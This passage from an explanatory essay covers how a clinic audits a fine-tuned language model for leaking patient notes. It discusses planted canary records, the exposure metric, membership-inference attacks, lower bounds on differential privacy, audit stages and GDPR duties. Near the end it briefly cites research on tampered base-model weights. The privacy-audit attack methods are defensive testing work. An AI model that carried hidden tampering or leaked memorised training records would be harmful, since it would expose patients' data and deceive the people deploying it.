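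The clinic also needs records that it knows for certain were or were not in the training data. It can write several thousand fictional notes, choose 100 at random to add to the training data, and keep the rest out. Because the selection is random, the two groups differ only by chance, which avoids comparing the clinic's notes with notes in another hospital's style. The notes kept out never affect the model, so the clinic can make as many as it needs to measure a very low false positive rate. The 100 added notes must be medically sound because the model will learn from them.

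With 100 planted notes, the result is still approximate. If an attack finds 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If it finds none, the true detection rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 of the clinic's 2,000 real notes. Invented notes may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones. The clinic should therefore run a second test with real patients, keeping all notes from a random selection of them out of training.

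Marek and colleagues use planted records, often called canaries, to measure exposure. The attacker ranks a planted record among similar ones that the model has not seen, and

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With 256 candidates, a planted record has an exposure of 8 if it ranks first and 0 if it ranks last. Random ranking gives about 1.4 on average, so a positive exposure alone does not indicate a leak. At an ε of 0.1, the team measured about 1.44, which means the attack found almost nothing.

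Planted records can also reveal a false claim of differential privacy. If an attack detects 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0. If the clinic had claimed an ε of 1 per note, and sampling error could not explain the gap, there must be a mistake in either the training or the test. Running the same attack on the base model before fine-tuning would help show which one is wrong. However, a failed attack cannot prove that ε is small.

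### Four stages of auditing

An audit can also mislead if it gives the attacker the wrong models. Marek and colleagues describe four stages, which differ in what the attacker has and what the attacker is trying to find out.

| Stage | Models the attacker holds | What the attacker tries to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base | Was the text in the pretraining data? |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuned model | Was it in the fine-tuning data? |
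| Joint | Both | Was it in the fine-tuning data, or in both datasets? |
| Post-adaptation | Both | Was it in the pretraining data, given that it was not in the fine-tuning data? |

The second stage assumes an attacker who holds only the fine-tuned model. Because the clinic's base model is public, it needs the joint stage, which has three versions. The attacker may know that the text was absent from pretraining, know that it was present, or know only that it was in both datasets or in neither. The first version fits most patient notes, because they were never public. The second fits published guidelines that staff pasted into notes. The third would fit a supplier that had used the same hospital's records for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

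The post-adaptation stage matters because the clinic also inherits whatever the base model memorised. In the CNIL's hospital example, the first data to come out was from the public text.

The framework defines what each attacker holds, but with a public base the clinic must still decide how that attacker can use the fine-tuned model. An attacker with the fine-tuned model's weights can run tests that one who sees only drafted letters can't. The clinic should run the joint audit once with the weights, to see what would happen if they leaked, and once through the finished tool, to see what the outside practices could learn now.

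### Who is responsible

The organisation that fine-tunes the model bears most of the responsibility. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The CNIL expects the controller to usually be the model's provider, because the provider chooses the training data and the model's purpose. The clinic is the provider of the fine-tuned model. It also chooses the number of training passes and who gets access, both of which strongly affect leakage.

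A company that only hosts the model on the clinic's instructions is normally a processor, with its own duty to keep the data secure. It can stop returning token scores, keep logs and tell the clinic which outputs its software exposes. It would take on a controller's duties if it used the notes or the model for its own purposes. The outside practices may also have duties if they use the tool for their own patients. The EDPB expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to check, in proportion to the risk, that the developer did not train it unlawfully.

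The same rule requires the clinic to check its base model. The clinic should consider where the supplier's data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. If the supplier withholds its pretraining data, the clinic can't check much.

Undisclosed pretraining data is one of the best arguments for placing duties on suppliers. Marek and colleagues warn that without disclosure, no one can reason systematically about how pretraining data interacts with private records. This interaction matters because, in their tests, records similar to the pretraining data leaked more at the same ε. Zhang and colleagues' tampered base models are another argument, since only the supplier knows for certain what it did to the weights. The CNIL also notes that, in practice, a model's compliance with the GDPR depends heavily on its provider. The coalition that includes LDH argues more broadly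 for strict rules, saying that the demand for AI training data has become a pretext for weakening fundamental rights.

On the other side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that EU data protection law already lacks meaningful limits in practice. It supported an explicit legal basis for developing AI and an exception for sensitive data incidentally included in training. Suppliers can add that they never see the clinic's notes or control how it trains on them. Heavy duties could also lead them to stop releasing weights, and clinics would then have to send their notes to closed services, exposing every patient's record to another company.

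These objections are strong against making suppliers liable for leaks that the clinic's own training caused, but much weaker against requiring suppliers to describe the pretraining data or vouch for the integrity of the released weights. The clinic cannot do either of these itself, and a supplier can do both without seeing any patient notes.
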